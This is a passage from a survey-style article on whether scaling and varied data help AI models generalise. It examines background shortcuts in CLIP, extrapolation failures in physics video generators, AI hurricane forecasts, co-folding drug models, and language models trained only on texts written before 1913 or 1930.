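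### Polar bears on grass

An earlier test found a clearer benefit from size. For *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) collected photographs of 45 kinds of animal. For each kind, they chose one background on which a reference CLIP model did well and another on which it did badly. The reference model recognised 98% of polar bears on snow but only 71% on grass. They then tested other models, including these five, which all learned from the same 2 billion images and captions:

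| Model, smallest first | Accuracy on easy backgrounds | Accuracy on hard backgrounds | Drop in points | Error rate on hard backgrounds divided by error rate on easy ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 1.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| ViT-H/14 | 85.7% | 73.1% | 12.6 | 1.9 |
| ViT-G/14 | 86.8% | 73.3% | 13.5 | 2.0 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 1.9 |

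The drop roughly halves from the smallest model to the largest, and Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust. But the last column hardly changes, because the largest model makes about half as many errors as the smallest on both kinds of background. A hard background still nearly doubles the largest model's error rate. Larger models may therefore recognize animals better in general without depending less on the background.

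Curated data had a similar effect. A ViT-L/14 trained on a billion curated examples had a drop of only 9.4 points, but its error rate on hard backgrounds was still 1.9 times as high. More data without better selection did not reliably reduce the drop, which fits the levelling off in the car test.

The background may not explain the whole drop either. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that, for some models, a method designed to remove the background's influence left the gap nearly unchanged. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes the errors mainly to unusual viewpoints, differences in scale and confusion between similar categories. However, *From What to How* (2025) found that larger CLIP models were consistently better at telling true members of a class from misleading pictures.

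### Language models

There is less evidence on how size affects shortcuts in language models. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) compared three Tülu 3 models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the same examples. All three picked up accidental patterns from them. For instance, they tended to leave out the usual introductory sentence when a request contained the phrase "Write a Python function". The smallest model picked up the patterns most consistently, but there was no clear trend with size.

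In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025), models of three sizes learned to follow instructions from examples, some of which contained a misleading pattern. With one common training method, raising the share of such examples from 10% to 90% lowered the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter model by 4.2 points and that of the 3-billion-parameter model by 1.6 points. These results come from a single task, and another training method showed no consistent order by model size.

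Shortcuts can also replace steps of reasoning. A model might connect a singer directly with a capital city without working out which country the singer comes from. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, reports that performance fell by nearly a factor of three when researchers removed such direct associations. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that language models rely on accidental links between a sentence's grammar and its topic. It did not test models that write out their reasoning, which may avoid some of these errors.

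### Hidden cues in models trained without labels

One might hope that a model trained without category labels would learn about everything in an image instead of the one cue that gives away the label. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, found that such models have shortcuts too. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's body language.)

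Researchers built a COVID-19 detector on PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, using chest X-rays from two collections. The detector was 88.6% accurate overall. It was right about every scan in the older collection, which contained no COVID cases, but in the newer one it gave false alarms for 40% of the scans without COVID. The researchers traced which parts of two images made PubMedCLIP represent them as similar. In the COVID scans they show, those parts were written annotations.

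Other models used different shortcuts. CLIP represented two photographs of garbage trucks as similar because of a logo in the corner, and its accuracy on trucks fell from 85.0% to 80.5% when the researchers put a logo on every picture. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, two models that learn by matching different crops of the same photograph, relied on the truck itself. But on pictures of fish, all three models responded to the people and not to the fish.

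Kauffmann and colleagues blame the training methods more than the data. Text in an image helps CLIP find the matching caption, and a person in the middle of a photograph is enough to match two crops of it. More images would not remove the incentive to use these shortcuts. Based on Huh and colleagues' argument, a wider range of training tasks might remove it, because detecting a person in the middle of the picture doesn't help with every task.

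### What varied data add

CLIP recognises drawings and paintings much better than earlier image networks did. Fang and colleagues showed in 2022 that this came from the kind of data CLIP was trained on, not from the amount of data or the use of captions. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues found that much of the advantage came from the millions of drawings and paintings already in the training data.

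Researchers trained one CLIP model on 57 million natural photographs and another on 57 million random web images, of which roughly 8–14% were drawings, paintings and the like. The two did about equally well on photographs. On drawings and paintings, the model trained only on photographs was right 17.8% of the time and the other 39.6%. The relative gap was much the same with 4 million images as with 57 million. Training on photographs still helped with drawings, because models trained on more photographs needed far fewer drawings to reach the same accuracy. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) likewise found that training on a wider range of styles helped CLIP with an unseen style, though not as much as training on similar examples.

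*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) tested the effects of the amount and variety of training data separately, using simple images with controlled properties such as colour and shape. The network had to name both properties, including in combinations it had never seen. With four times as many images, accuracy was still 60–80% lower on new combinations than on familiar ones. This was almost inevitable, because each shape in this experiment's training images came in only one colour, so the network could name both properties from colour alone, however many images it was trained on.

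Showing the network more combinations worked much better:

- With fewer than 10% of the possible combinations, it did no better than chance on new ones.
- With 25–75%, probes could read both properties from its representation, and it got 60–80% of new combinations right.
- With more than 75%, it was right over 90% of the time on most data sets. Its representation of a red square was now close to the sum of one vector for "red" and another for "square".

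Uselis and colleagues prove that when the representation is exactly such a sum, and the vectors are suitably independent, two combinations per value are enough to classify all the others. Getting a network to learn such a representation is difficult. Even a collection of 400 million captioned images contains few or no examples of many plausible pairs, such as "melted apple". The pretrained vision models they tested, including CLIP and DINOv2, only partly had this additive structure.

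### Shortcuts and latent structure

The hospital in the pneumonia example is one of the hidden variables that produced the scans, so a network that recognises hospitals has learned something true about how the data were generated. Its mistake is about cause and effect, because moving a patient to another hospital changes the token on the scan but not the patient's lungs. Shortcuts are therefore compatible with Huh and colleagues' claim, which concerns only the statistics of events.

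A network that makes an error because of a shortcut may still encode the right variable. For example, the ideal cow-and-camel network encodes shape but still answers "camel".

A model can avoid one shortcut by using another. For example, a network that told stars from moons by counting white pixels would pass a test that moved the shapes around. In *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) tested whether vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, resist different misleading cues equally well. In one test, they erased an object from a photograph, left its usual surroundings, and asked whether the object was there. In another, they pasted misleading text onto pictures. Among 18 models, those that resisted one of these cues were no more likely to resist the other (a rank correlation of −0.34, with a wide margin of error). The models' ranking on questions about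 random objects was also nearly unrelated to how often they reported absent objects that the scene suggested.

Resistance to shortcuts may still be partly a general skill. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models on 124 misleading patterns found in real questions about images. Even the best models often relied on these patterns. Further training on artificial examples of some patterns made models better at handling others, but somewhat reduced their overall performance.

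All these tests require someone to have identified the shortcut, as does the method in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), which edits the shortcut in a text in several ways and combines the model's answers. People know that the background doesn't determine whether an animal is a cow or a camel, but for a protein or a storm, they may not know which of the features a model uses are shortcuts until its predictions fail under new conditions.

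## Video, weather and molecular models outside their training range

Researchers can check a model of the physical world against physics as well as against held-back data. They can roll a ball more slowly than any ball in the training videos, train a weather model without any severe storms and then test it on one, or alter a protein so that a drug should no longer bind to it. A model that has learned the governing rules should predict all of these cases correctly, because the rules haven't changed.

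### Balls at unfamiliar speeds

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained video generators on videos of a simulated two-dimensional world. Each video showed a ball rolling at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, or a ball falling in a curve under gravity. A generator received the first three frames of a 32-frame video, which are enough to work out the balls' speeds, and had to produce the rest. The researchers then compared the speeds in the generated video with those in the simulation.

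The networks ranged from 22.5 million to 310 million parameters, and the training sets from 30,000 to 3 million videos. Larger networks and more data both helped on new videos with speeds and sizes within the training range. For the rolling ball, the average error in speed fell from 0.022 for the smallest network with the least data to 0.012 for the largest with the most. The measurement itself has an error of about 0.010, so there was little left to improve.

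With speeds or sizes outside the training range, that largest network had an error of 0.427, about 36 times its error within the range. A medium-sized network had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 as its training data grew a hundredfold, with no clear trend. A network with 456 million parameters did no better.

Kang and colleagues trained a network on videos of balls moving at speeds between 2.5 and 4, then showed it slower balls. In the videos it generated, the balls tended to speed up towards the training range. More training videos from the same range could hardly have helped, because they fit more than one law. "A ball keeps its speed" and "a ball moves at the nearest speed between 2.5 and 4" predict exactly the same training videos, so the KL divergence is zero for both. The slower balls in the generated videos behaved much as the second law implies.

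Filling in the range of training speeds helped. When the training speeds ran only from 1.0 to 1.25 and from 3.75 to 4.0, the speeds of medium-speed balls drifted towards one of those two ranges. As the researchers narrowed the gap, the network got most of the missing speeds right, even though the number of training videos stayed the same. In collisions, it also handled missing pairs of speeds well if the training pairs surrounded them, and badly otherwise.

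### Copying the nearest example

Kang and colleagues conclude that the networks imitate the closest training example instead of applying a rule. In one experiment, they trained a network on videos of red balls and blue squares, then showed it a blue ball. The ball turned into a blue square immediately after the given frames. In all 1,400 test cases, the network kept the object's colour and changed its shape. No object in the training videos changed shape, so "objects keep their shape" fitted the data as well as "blue things are square", but the network behaved according to the second rule. Similar tests of other properties gave a consistent ranking, with networks preserving colour over size, size over speed, and speed over shape.

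Another experiment is harder to explain this way. The researchers added mirror-image videos to the training set, so that it showed fast balls moving in both directions. After this training, a slow ball moving right sometimes turned round and moved left. The researchers suggest that the reversed videos were the closest match. But a ball moving right at a speed of 1.0 differs in velocity by 1.5 from the slowest ball moving right in training, and by 3.5 from the slowest one moving left. The network may have been choosing among several roughly similar examples, since three frames of a slow ball show little movement in either direction.

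Copying is probably not the whole explanation. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) tested image generators on simple skills, such as drawing an object of a given size or in a given position. At all but one of the sizes tested outside the training range, the generator beat a baseline that used the nearest training case. It could extrapolate, but only slightly. For positions between those in the training data, it was within two pixels of the target 97.4% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 49% at 4.6 pixels beyond the training range and 11% at 5.8 pixels. It sometimes drew several circles instead of one.

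### Familiar objects in new combinations

In their third kind of test, Kang and colleagues used more complicated scenes, in which a red ball and four other objects fell and collided. They chose the four from eight types, including jars, bars and sticks, which gives 70 possible combinations. They kept 10 combinations for testing and trained networks on 6, 30 or 60 of the others. People judged whether the generated videos broke the laws of physics.

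| Combinations in training | Training videos | Parameters | Implausible videos, familiar combinations | Implausible videos, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 million | 456 million | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3 million | 456 million | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 6 million | 456 million | 2% | 10% |
| 60 | 6 million | 89.5 million | 3% | 24% |

Scale made a large difference here. The number of videos and the number of combinations rose together, so we can't tell from the table alone which mattered. However, 0.6 million videos were enough to bring the error rate on familiar combinations down to 3%, so the added variety probably accounted for most of the improvement. The smallest training set included every pair of object types, but the network still failed on two thirds of the new scenes. Uselis and colleagues found the same dependence on variety in still images.

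The networks could also combine events. One network was trained on videos of a blue square moving while a red ball stayed still, and of the red ball bouncing off a wall while the square stayed still. It then correctly generated videos in which both moved at once.

### Larger video models and different designs

Kang and colleagues' networks were small and learned only from cartoons of balls and bars, whereas commercial video generators have learned from far more varied footage. According to *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025), Google's Veo 3 can show a basketball bouncing down a staircase in a way consistent with gravity and conservation of momentum. But a few good clips don't establish that a model has learned physical laws. The survey *World Models* (June 2026) concludes that current generators still capture regularities that accompany physical behaviour without enforcing the laws themselves.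 It leaves open whether passively watching video can ever be enough, or whether a model must also act.

The usual tests of such generators are looser than Kang and colleagues' measurements. *WorldModelBench* (2025) gives a video one point for each of five laws it obeys. Its law of gravity, for example, rules out objects that float, so a ball that falls 20% too slowly could easily pass. The benchmark also words Newton's first law as a ban on objects moving without external forces, which is closer to Aristotle's physics than to Newton's. In Newton's physics, a ball rolling at constant speed, as in Kang and colleagues' simplest videos, needs no force to keep it moving.

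Some failures depend on how a model represents a scene. *Learning 3D-Gaussian Simulators from RGB Videos* (2025) compares a simulator that keeps an explicit three-dimensional state with a fine-tuned version of Cosmos, Nvidia's video model. When the researchers removed the ground, a change neither model had seen in training, their simulator still produced physically consistent motion, while Cosmos often left the objects hanging in the air. When they added more objects, Cosmos merged the objects into a single mass before they touched. The comparison favours the simulator somewhat, since the researchers could edit its scene directly but had to edit Cosmos's input images.

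The order in which a model generates frames can matter as much. *ViDecide* (2026) trained video models to solve puzzles by generating a video of the solution. In Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets, the training puzzles had up to three boxes and the test puzzles had four or five. In FlowFree, the training boards had at most 8×8 squares and the test boards had 9×9. Models that generated all the frames together solved almost none of the larger puzzles. Models that generated one frame at a time, each based on the frames before it, solved 32–51%, and further training on their own generated videos raised this to 38–74%.

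This suggests that a network that must carry the state forward one step at a time is more likely to learn a reusable rule. Kang and colleagues' networks processed all the frames of a video together, which may explain part of their failure. But a puzzle with five boxes requires a longer combination of the moves used with three, rather than a new value such as an unfamiliar speed.

### Where hurricanes go and how hard they blow

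Weather is a harder test for the sceptics because AI models already forecast it very well. A Google DeepMind model predicted storm paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts through 6 September of the 2026 hurricane season, by up to 30% at five days (Michael Lowry, *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, September 2026).

Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared three AI models on 178 tropical cyclones with the leading European physics-based system, which computes the weather from equations for the motion and heating of the air. Each system produced about 50 forecasts per storm, covering 15 days. The researchers scored the forecasts by how much probability they assigned to the places where the storm actually went. In 2025, FGN, a DeepMind model, beat the physics-based system on about 90% of the 41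 storms that could be compared, and GenCast, an earlier DeepMind model, beat it on 78%.

The AI models outperformed the physics-based system by a wider margin around cyclones than across the globe. If they worked only in common conditions, one would expect the margin to be narrower around cyclones.

FGN also learned a relationship that its training objective did not directly reward. In strong cyclones, high winds go with low pressure at the centre. The objective scored each variable at each place separately, so a network could in principle have scored well without matching the winds to the pressures. Yet the rank correlation between peak wind and lowest pressure was −0.83 in FGN's forecasts, compared with −0.88 in the reference data. Chalumeau and colleagues caution that this doesn't show FGN has learned the physical mechanism, and they leave open whether the match comes from the objective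 or from the network's structure.

The winds themselves were too weak in both DeepMind models. A likely reason lies in the training data. The models learned mostly from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that itself underestimates the peak winds of cyclones. Later fine-tuning on data with stronger winds did not remove the bias, and the predicted winds stayed closer to those in ERA5. If this explanation is right, the models have learned the process that generated their data, including the errors of the reconstruction. More data from the same reconstruction would reinforce the bias. (It is evidently not an obstacle in every system, because Lowry reported that DeepMind's model kept pace with the official forecasts of storm strength in 2026.)

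### Storms that the training data lacked

Most of these cyclones were new storms of a familiar kind. To test a model on an unfamiliar kind, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained versions of FourCastNet, an earlier AI weather model, on data without cyclones of Category 3 or above, then tested them on Category 5 storms. These versions forecast the world's weather about as well as one trained on all the data, but they could not accurately forecast the strongest storms. A network that had learned how cyclones intensify should have been able to forecast stronger storms than those it was trained on.

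When Sun and colleagues removed strong storms from the training data for only one ocean basin, however, the model kept some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms there. It had evidently applied what it learned from strong storms in other basins, though it could not forecast storms stronger than any it had trained on. Similarly, Kang and colleagues' generators could recombine familiar objects but could not handle a new speed.

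AI models can predict rare behaviour poorly even when nobody has removed it from the training data. Pangu-Weather, an AI model from the technology company Huawei, predicted typhoon tracks better than physics-based models overall in 2020–2024. But *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that it did worse than those models on the few typhoons that turned abruptly, such as Khanun in 2023. Chalumeau and colleagues also cite an April 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues in which physics-based models did better than AI models on record-breaking weather extremes. Neither result shows how FGN would do on the same events.

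### Disturbing a simulated atmosphere

A model could forecast weather well by recognising patterns, so Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, tested Pangu-Weather on conditions unlike real weather. In four classic experiments, they added disturbances to a steady, time-averaged atmosphere, which never occurs on a real day. In one, they kept adding heat at a place in the tropics. Theory predicts that this will produce the Matsuno–Gill response, a particular pattern of winds and pressure around the heat source, and large waves that travel towards the poles. Pangu-Weather produced both. Hakim and Masanam conclude that it encodes realistic physics in all four experiments.

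This is some of the best evidence that a network trained on passively collected data can predict the effects of an intervention. The data helped somewhat because tropical heating varies naturally, for example during El Niño, but it never varies while the rest of the atmosphere stays steady.

The same type of model passes this test but fails on hidden Category 5 storms. One possible explanation is that the strange atmosphere consisted of familiar parts, whereas the centre of a Category 5 storm has local conditions that were absent from the reduced training data. Air responds to differences in pressure and temperature everywhere, so the training data contain a huge number of examples of the local rules, and the network only had to combine them in an unusual setting. The success with storms from other oceans fits this explanation, but no experiment has tested it directly.

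AI weather models may have a separate weakness in how they handle very small disturbances. In the real atmosphere, these can grow until they change the weather far away, which is called the butterfly effect. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) asks in its full title whether the lack of this effect in accurate AI weather models is a feature or a bug. The lack may do little harm to forecasts, since nobody can observe such small disturbances, but it is an important difference between the model and the atmosphere.

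### Drugs in altered binding sites

Co-folding models predict how a protein and a smaller molecule, such as a drug, fit together. According to *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*, AlphaFold3, the best-known such model, placed the small molecule within 2 ångströms (0.2 billionths of a metre) of its true position in 80.5% of cases on a standard benchmark. This rose to 93.2% when researchers specified which pocket of the protein to use.

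A small molecule stays in a protein's pocket because their shapes fit and their atoms attract each other. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) altered pockets so that the molecule should no longer bind, but the models could still place it in its old position. The researchers conclude that the predictions diverge significantly from physical behaviour and that the models may have overfitted, learning particular examples instead of general principles.

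The models may have relied on the rest of the protein, which the researchers had not changed. For nearly every natural protein, a model can make a good guess at where a molecule binds from the pocket that holds it in similar proteins. The models would then be using the protein's family as a shortcut, much as an image classifier might identify cows by the grass behind them.

The result is less decisive about whether a model represents the drug as binding. A co-folding model has to place the molecule somewhere, even if the molecule wouldn't bind. Its training data also consist mainly of pairs that bind, because those are the pairs whose joint structure scientists can determine. Predicting the old position is still wrong when the altered pocket has no room for the molecule, because two atoms can't occupy the same place.

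*Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* reaches a similar conclusion without altering any proteins. The models' accuracy depended strongly on how similar a test case was to the training data, on every measure of success used. Some errors occurred because the model never generated the correct position, and others because it ranked a wrong position above the correct one. The ranking errors suggest that the models don't reliably identify which arrangement is physically favourable.

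Some indirect evidence suggests that these networks have learned real energetics. Drug researchers have used structures from AlphaFold2, an earlier model that predicts proteins alone, to search for molecules that bind. In tests on known molecules, the predicted structures gave less accurate binding positions than experimental ones. But when researchers searched for *new* molecules, both kinds of structure led them to similar numbers, of similar quality. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* suggests that AlphaFold2 may have produced alternative low-energy shapes that the proteins can take, and that suit different molecules. If so, a prediction that counts as an error against one experimental structure may still be physically sound. This is a reason to be cautious about scores based on a single correct answer, but it doesn't explain why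 a molecule should stay in a site that no longer suits it.

### Language models that stop in 1913 or 1930

In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a test of whether a language model can go beyond its training data. Researchers would train the model only on what people had written by 1911 and see whether it could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

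The test needs a new model, because asking an existing one to ignore later knowledge doesn't work reliably, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out. Later ideas can still influence its answers. Several groups have therefore trained models on old texts alone:

- Ranke-4B is a family of models with 4 billion parameters and cut-off years from 1913 to 1946, according to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026).
- TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion parameters and a cut-off of 1913. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, used 2,344 historical events to test what it knows and whether it sticks to its cut-off.
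- Talkie has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, repeat Hassabis's question about relativity but report no attempt to answer it.

The closest attempt is Machina Mirabilis, a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained only on texts written before 1900. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an Einstein-style scientific breakthrough?", Zhang 2026) summarises a report on it in *Nature*. Hla described experimental results to the model, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. It once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. Mostly it failed, producing plausible phrases from old physics without connecting the phenomena.

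Hla also gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift who can't tell gravity from acceleration. This was one of the main ideas behind general relativity, so even a success would have shown only that a model could work out the rest of the theory from Einstein's starting point.

So far, a small model has mostly failed a version of the test, and no one has tried it with a model comparable to today's leading systems. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues described talkie as the largest model of its kind they knew of, and their next step was to build one at the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. These failures are therefore weak evidence about what a much larger model could do.

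Training on old data also makes a model's successes and failures hard to interpret. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the United Nations because later text slipped through the filters. It was also trained on poor scans. In controlled experiments, models trained on text from conventional scanning software learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple cleaning of the scanned text raised this to about 70%.

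Levine and colleagues ran an easier test of whether models can go beyond their training data. They gave models trained on text from before 1931 a few example programs in Python, a language that didn't exist until decades later, and asked for new ones. Performance improved slowly but steadily with scale. All the correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to an example. In the best case, a model called talkie was given a function that encodes text by shifting each letter forward by five places, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

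Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that scaling up language models would not be enough for them to discover relativity. Language models generalise from many examples and can increasingly derive consequences from given assumptions, but Einstein had few observations to generalise from and had to invent the assumptions. The observations also allowed other explanations. Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's laws explain, and astronomers had tried to account for this with an undiscovered planet, which could fit the orbit without changing those laws.

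This is a good argument that prediction alone would not have led to relativity. It is a weaker argument that language models can't arrive at such a theory, because humans did so with the same scarce data, and the paper offers a case study instead of an experiment. Zhang reports that in May 2026 an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Sendhil Mullainathan, who also worked on the orbit experiment, called this real conceptual progress because the AI had introduced some new, small-scale abstractions. The disproof is still a result within accepted mathematics, not a new theory of nature.

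*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) recommends historical tests as well as tests in artificial worlds with hidden laws. Artificial worlds avoid leaked knowledge, and researchers can produce as much data as they like.

### Size, variety and design

Model size helped most where the training data already covered the parts of a problem. With 60 combinations of objects, the larger of Kang and colleagues' video networks produced implausible videos less than half as often as the smaller one. Size did not help with unfamiliar speeds. Among the weather models, GenCast, with 57 million parameters, located storms better than FourCastNet 3, with 711 million, on 62% of the storms from 2021 to 2023, though the two also differ in design and GenCast does far more computation for each forecast. *Wieszcz-XIX* cites earlier work showing that language models get worse on text written after their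 training period and that scale alone does not fix this.

Wider data helped in almost every domain, and sometimes researchers can make the data themselves. *PISA Experiments* (2025) improved existing video generators by training them further on simulated clips of falling objects. The generators also improved on real footage, though less than in simulation. In *Gray Swan Factory* (2026), Hakim and Agrawal slightly altered the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona (2022) in a weather model until the storm turned west like Hurricane Sandy (2012), with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. They suggest using such storms as training data. Pharmaceutical researchers have many records of molecules that did not bind, which could teach a model to recognize unsuitable pockets.

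In the first two cases, the extra data come from a simulator, so they can only be as accurate as the physics built into it. A network trained on them is partly learning laws that people already knew and supplied, as in the orbit experiments.

Some errors need a remedy other than more data or a larger model. Generating frames in order let video models solve puzzles that they had almost entirely failed to solve with the same training data, and an explicit three-dimensional state kept objects from hanging in the air. Correcting the weather models' underestimates of hurricane winds probably requires better measurements, because the reference data also understate them. The measurements that would decide whether a new theory is right may not exist yet. General relativity predicts that starlight bends, but astronomers first measured the effect in 1919, four years after Einstein completed the theory.
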